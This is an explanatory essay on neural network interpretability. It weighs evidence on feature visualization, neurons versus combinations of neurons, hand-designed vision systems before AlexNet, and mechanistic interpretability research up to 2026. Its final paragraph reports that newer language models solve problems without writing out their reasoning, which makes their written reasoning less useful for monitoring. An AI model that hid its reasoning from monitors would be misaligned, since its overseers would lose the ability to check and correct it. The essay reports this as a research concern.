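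The online participants got 60% right with no reference images, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with photographs and other alternatives. The synthetic images helped a little, but they didn't have the expected advantage over the alternatives.

Zimmermann's group extended the first kind of test to more networks in 2023 and concluded that bigger models were no easier to interpret. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) reported the group's average score for the units of one network, ResNet50, as about 83%, and got 78.8% when they repeated the task. They also noticed that participants can answer correctly without working out what a unit detects. If its strongest images are all of fish and its weakest are all of dogs, for example, a participant can just pick the fish. Scores like Borowski's 92% may therefore overstate how much people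 understood.

### Does the network process them like photographs?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested the pictures without asking people to interpret them. If a synthetic "cat" image shows how InceptionV1 recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as a photograph of a cat. They made synthetic images for the final classes and compared the activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored around 0, which means a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

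Researchers have also proved a limit of feature visualization. Knowing which input activates a unit most, and which least, doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict its response to other inputs, even roughly. Two units could have identical feature visualizations because the same image activates both most strongly, even if one responds to most cats and the other to almost none. Somebody with access to a network can also rebuild it so that its visualizations show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy hardly changes.

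The layer-by-layer result is the strongest reason to doubt the pictures in everyday use, since nobody had tampered with that network. But it covers only pictures of the final classes, and most of the pictures in the video are of units or combinations of units in earlier layers. The proof concerns what feature visualizations can guarantee, so they may still often be informative for the networks people actually train.

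Defenders of the pictures reasonably reply that the pictures are meant to suggest hypotheses. Olah and colleagues had already advised making several varied images and checking the resulting guess against photographs, as they did with the dog fur. Carter and colleagues say the atlas revealed the baseball problem before they knew to look for it, and pasting in a baseball was a test that could have failed. Geirhos and colleagues mostly agree. They recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always together with other methods.

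A viewer who sees an atlas tile that looks like a leopard has a decent hypothesis, but not yet a finding.

### One neuron or many?

The video mostly presents AlexNet one kernel at a time. A good picture of a single unit (often called a neuron) doesn't settle whether single units are the right thing to look at. Much of the evidence on that question comes from AlexNet itself.

Some evidence favors individual neurons. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a test on the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. The researchers replaced the neurons with random combinations of them, which keeps all the information but mixes it up. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so training had evidently lined up many concepts with individual neurons.

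Random combinations are a weak comparison, though. Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025). Principal components are combinations of neurons chosen so that the first captures as much of the variation in a layer's activations as possible, the second captures as much of the remainder as possible, and so on. The researchers showed 22 participants two rows of images for each neuron or component, one in order of activation and one shuffled, and asked which row changed smoothly from left to right. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer.

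In AlexNet's sixth layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variation, while it took 2,782 of the 4,096 neurons to account for the same share. Components are defined to capture as much variation as possible, so fewer of them were bound to be needed, but the gap could have been much smaller. Dey and colleagues also removed components and neurons from the network, starting with those that varied most. In most layers, removing components hurt accuracy more than removing neurons, which suggests that the network depends on the components.

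Colin and colleagues ran the larger test, with 481 participants across three experiments. They used a method that finds recurring combinations of neurons, and matched each combination to a neuron of similar importance to the network's output. To limit the fish-and-dogs problem, they chose contrasting images with the same or related labels. Participants picked the right image 76.2% of the time for ResNet50's neurons and 85.1% for its combinations. For VGG16, an older network, the figures were 77.1% and 81.5%. Combinations became easier to interpret in deeper layers, but single neurons didn't reliably. So a neuron is a much better place to start than a random direction, but a well-chosen combination is usually better than either.

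Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) note in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* that testing people is slow and that Zimmermann's 2023 experiments cost $12,000. They automated the judgment with a program that measures how similar a unit's top images are to one another, and their score also ranked combinations of neurons above single neurons. But when they compared the underlying similarity measure with human choices, it agreed well only in early layers. Even there it reached at most 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

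In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues compared the standard measures of how interpretable a sparse autoencoder's image features are with a new measure, which they checked in a user study. For the new measure, a language model describes a feature's likely meaning and then predicts the feature's activations from that description. The standard measures correlated neither with the new one nor with one another, so a good score on a standard measure is little reason to expect people to find the features meaningful.

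## Did AI trade understanding for performance in 2012?

The Welch Labs video supports the claims that learned features replaced expert-designed ones and that most of a modern model's units have no obvious name. Both are true, but neither shows that anyone understood the 2011 program well. Read literally, the video's title makes the broader claim that people understood AI until AlexNet and then stopped. One viewer joked in the comments that this was also "the moment it started working", which makes it sound as if AI traded understanding for performance.

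The best argument for the video's title comes from chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website for their AI risk book, *If Anyone Builds It*. They say the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, could have explained exactly what every number in it meant, and wouldn't have included a part without knowing what it did. Training creates millions of parts without anybody knowing what they do, which is why people call modern models "grown, not built", a phrase repeated in Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*.

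But Deep Blue only had to play chess. Nobody ever built a program that could recognize leopards in photographs and in which every number had a known meaning. It is fairer to compare AlexNet with the image-recognition programs of 2011.

"Understanding" can also mean at least four things here:

- knowing how the numbers in the system got their values
- knowing what its parts represent
- knowing why it gave a particular photograph a particular label
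- knowing in advance which photographs it will get wrong

Researchers still had the first of these in 2012, since Krizhevsky and colleagues knew the rule that adjusted every weight. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this sort of knowledge to knowing the physics of a car's differential, the part that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. An answer about quantum fields won't help someone who wants to know how the gears work. The argument over the title is about the other three.

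### How the 2011 winner worked

Florent Perronnin and Jorge Sánchez, of Xerox's European research center, won the 2011 contest with a top-5 error of about 26%. Their program measured small patches of each image, summarized the measurements in one long list, and used that list to score each class.

The measurements included SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999. SIFT describes an image patch by its edges. It divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid and adds up how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell. That gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, and a person can say what each one measures, such as how much the top left cell brightens toward the right.

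A photograph yields thousands of these descriptors, and the program has to combine them. The simplest way is a "bag of features". The program groups similar descriptors into clusters, called visual words, and counts how often each one occurs in the image, ignoring where it occurs. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) compares this to counting the words in a document.

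Perronnin and Sánchez used a richer summary, the Fisher vector, which also records how the descriptors differ from the center of their cluster. Leaving out a scaling constant, its first half has this entry for cluster k:

Σₜ γₜ(k) (xₜ − μₖ) / σₖ

Here xₜ is a descriptor, γₜ(k) is the probability that it belongs to cluster k, and μₖ and σₖ are the cluster's center and spread. The second half does something similar for the spread. Suppose each descriptor is a single number, the clusters are centered on 0 and 10 with a spread of 1, and an image has the descriptors 1, 2 and 9. The bag of features records the counts 2 and 1. The Fisher vector records 1 + 2 = 3 for the first cluster and 9 − 10 = −1 for the second, which shows that the first group lies above its center and the second below.

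Finally, a linear classifier computes one weighted sum of the entries for each class.

People designed SIFT by hand, but the clusters came from statistics and the weights came from training. Researchers commonly compressed each descriptor to 64 numbers and used 256 clusters, which makes a Fisher vector of 2 × 64 × 256 = 32,768 entries. They often computed one vector for the whole image and one for each of three horizontal strips, for 131,072 entries in all. A linear classifier for 1,000 classes then needs about 131 million weights, more than twice as many as AlexNet.

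Still, the weights act directly on the summary, so a researcher could calculate exactly how much each entry added to the score for "leopard". It was harder to say what a particular entry, such as entry 20,417, represented in the photograph.

### The sea water that looked like a car

One viewer objected to the title, arguing that the handcrafted systems were "no simpler to understand (if not harder)", that they mostly didn't work, and that it was hard to tell why.

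*HOGgles* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2013), published the year after AlexNet, provides good evidence for this. It studied detectors that used HOG, a hand-designed relative of SIFT that also records edge directions in a grid of cells. In its opening example, a detector mistook a patch of sea water for a car. According to the paper, researchers often couldn't explain such errors, and some blamed the features, others the training data or the learning algorithm.

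To find out, they turned the features back into pictures. Many different images have the same HOG features, so this has no exact answer. Vondrick and colleagues instead learned roughly a thousand pairs of building blocks from about a million image patches. Each pair consists of an image pattern and the HOG features that go with it. Given the features y of a new patch, their program finds the mixture α of HOG blocks that comes closest, then mixes the image blocks in the same proportions:

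y ≈ Vα, and the picture is x = Uα

The columns of V are the HOG blocks and those of U are the image blocks.

In images reconstructed from their HOG features, the sea water looked like a car, and other false alarms also looked like the objects the detector had reported. Given those features, "car" was a reasonable answer. More training data probably wouldn't have fixed the error, because HOG had already discarded what distinguished the water from a car.

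Vondrick and colleagues also tested how well people could read HOG, a hand-designed feature. They showed participants 2,000 patches from 20 categories, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. People recruited online named the right category 19% of the time from the standard HOG diagram and 38% of the time from the new pictures. Computer vision PhD students at MIT were right 23% of the time from the standard diagram.

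In *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), the longer journal version, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues had people do the detector's entire job using HOG pictures. The participants matched the detector on cars, did slightly better on chairs, and did slightly worse on people. They were nearly perfect on chairs when they saw the original photographs.

This shows the viewer was mostly right. Experts in 2011 knew what each HOG number measured, but often didn't know why a detector had made a mistake or which images it would get wrong next. These detectors were not the contest winner, but they used closely related features. The hand-designed systems did have one advantage. Their features stayed fixed during training, so Vondrick and colleagues could ask whether the features or the learning algorithm was at fault. In AlexNet, training shapes the features and the classifier together. Even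 so, the 2015 paper applied the same inversion method to AlexNet's last convolutional layer and recovered blurry versions of the original shapes and colors.

AlexNet wasn't the first opaque network either. LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that a system built around their networks was reading several million bank checks a day. Trained networks were already hard enough to understand that researchers were developing methods to extract readable rules from them, which Robert Andrews and colleagues surveyed in 1995. In 1996, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published Trepan, a method that fed a network made-up inputs and grew a decision tree that imitated its outputs.

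In 2012, an opaque network became the best program for recognizing photographs, and most of the field soon switched to networks like it.

### Did better performance require it?

The idea of a trade-off is older than AlexNet. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He thought accuracy generally required more complicated methods.

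Breiman did not much regret this, because understanding a simple model that predicts badly may tell you little about the world. He preferred to get an accurate model first and then study it, which is roughly what interpretability researchers do now.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, rejected the trade-off as a general rule in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). In her best-known example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offenses predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. She reasons that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

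This works best when each input already has a consistent meaning. "Number of past offenses" means the same thing for every defendant, but a given pixel might show an ear in one photograph and grass in the next. Something has to turn pixels into meaningful features before a short list of rules can use them. For this, Rudin and colleagues also proposed a network that compares parts of an image with typical parts from the training photographs. Brendel and Bethge object that two images can be close together inside a network without sharing anything a person would recognize.

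Their own experiment tests the trade-off on ImageNet itself. They altered ResNet-50, a later and deeper network than AlexNet, so that it could only look at small patches. It turns each patch p into a list of 2,048 numbers, f(p). A linear classifier scores the list, and the score for a class is the average over all N patches:

score(c) = (1/N) Σₚ w_c · f(p)

If three patches score 6, 1 and −1 for "tench", a kind of fish, the image scores their average, 2. You can see exactly how much each patch contributed, and moving the patches around doesn't change the score.

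The network's top-5 error was 19.5% with patches of 17 × 17 pixels, close to the 18.2% of a single AlexNet. With 33 × 33 patches it was 12.4%, lower than AlexNet's winning 15.3%. VGG-16, an ordinary network from 2014, still did better, at 9.9%.

The patches also explain some odd behavior. The strongest evidence for "tench" often turned out to be human fingers against a greenish background, because people hold this fish up like a trophy in photographs. The network labeled one photograph of a cleaver a Granny Smith apple because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like apple. These findings help explain why the network chose a label, and they suggest which photographs would fool it.

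However, f is still a deep network. With the formula, Brendel and Bethge can show that a patch of fingers counted toward "tench", but not how dozens of layers turned those pixels into 2,048 numbers. They say openly that by interpretability they mean how the network combines evidence from patches. The design was also slower, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570 for the ordinary ResNet-50. It came seven years after AlexNet and used much of what people had since learned about training deep networks, so it doesn't show that anybody could have built it in 2012.

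So AlexNet's accuracy didn't require giving up knowledge of which patches mattered, but it may have required learned features. According to Brendel and Bethge, the best bag-of-features programs before deep learning had a top-5 error of about 25%. Replacing the hand-designed features with learned ones, while keeping the simple sum over patches, cut that error in half.

Some ordinary networks may have been making decisions in a similar way. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images to remove the overall shapes but keep the textures, VGG-16's top-5 accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the images much harder to recognize. Deeper networks depended more on how distant parts of an image fit together.

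### What researchers understand in 2026

Researchers now know far more about what happens inside neural networks than anyone did in 2012. Anthropic's study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Welch Labs covered in a later video, is one of the most complete examples from a full-size model.

The task is to continue a text whose lines all have about the same length. Suppose lines are at most 60 characters long, the current line has 54, and the next word is "aluminum". The word has eight characters and only six fit, so the model should start a new line. The model receives text in chunks without their lengths, which it has to learn in training.

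The model adds up the lengths of the chunks since the last line break to place its character count on the six-dimensional curve. Anthropic's researchers found that the model represents the line width on a similar curve. Attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a text, rotates one curve relative to the other so that the two line up when the end of the line is a certain distance away.

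A circle shows the idea, though the real curve is more complicated. At 4 degrees per character, a count of 55 is at 220° and a width of 60 is at 240°. Rotating the count by 20° makes it point the same way as the width. The dot product of two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so with this rotation it reaches its maximum of 1 when exactly five characters remain. With 15 remaining, the angle is 40° and the dot product is about 0.77. Several such detectors, each with its own rotation, can together estimate the space left. The model then compares that estimate with the length of the next word.

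That explains what the parts represent and why the model starts a new line. It is a much better account than anyone has of AlexNet's face detector, but it covers only one small skill.

Researchers can sometimes also fix an error this way. In 2024, many chatbots said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how the research lab Transluce traced this answer in a version of Llama 3.1 to some activations related to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. Suppressing the activations for dates and verses produced the right answer. Yudkowsky praised the work but noted that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

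These successes haven't added up to an understanding of a whole model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025), who runs Anthropic, called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", but argued that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. "Essentially unprecedented" seems a bit strong, since aspirin was on sale for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, lists even the basic question of how to divide a network into parts as unsolved.

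Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has become less hopeful about a full explanation. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda described moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda says researchers can see every number in a network but don't know what the numbers mean. They do have an advantage over neuroscientists, because they can rerun a network with one thing changed. For example, they can ask a model which sport Babe Ruth played, replace some of its activations with those from the same question about Michael Jordan, and see which replacements change the answer from "baseball" to "basketball".

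Even then, it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion. Nanda discusses a well-known experiment that seemed to edit a model's knowledge so that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The model gave train directions to Rome, but the edit overrode the old fact without replacing it. When later researchers mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model again answered Rome.

Both leading teams have since changed direction. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could make measurable progress on. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

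Simple tools can be useful without a complete explanation, so this doesn't mean the field has given up. Wiblin, summarizing the Nanda interview, reports that probes, which check a model's activations for a direction associated with some concept, identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that translates a middle layer's activations into words. The original version measures how small changes in the activations would affect the model's later output, and averages this over many pieces of text. The new one first sorts the activations into groups and discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the results as preliminary.

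Understanding has grown since 2012, but the systems have grown much faster. A researcher today could explain far more of AlexNet than Krizhevsky could, but a smaller share of the best current model than Perronnin could explain of the 2011 winner. The video's title is reasonable if it refers to that smaller share. But if it means that people once knew why their image-recognition programs made mistakes and then forgot, the sea water example is a good counterexample.

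Today, people may really be losing one way of understanding AI. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have learned a lot by reading it. Nanda called this convenient but "very fragile". Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one of Lindsey's main reasons for putting more effort into reading the activations directly.
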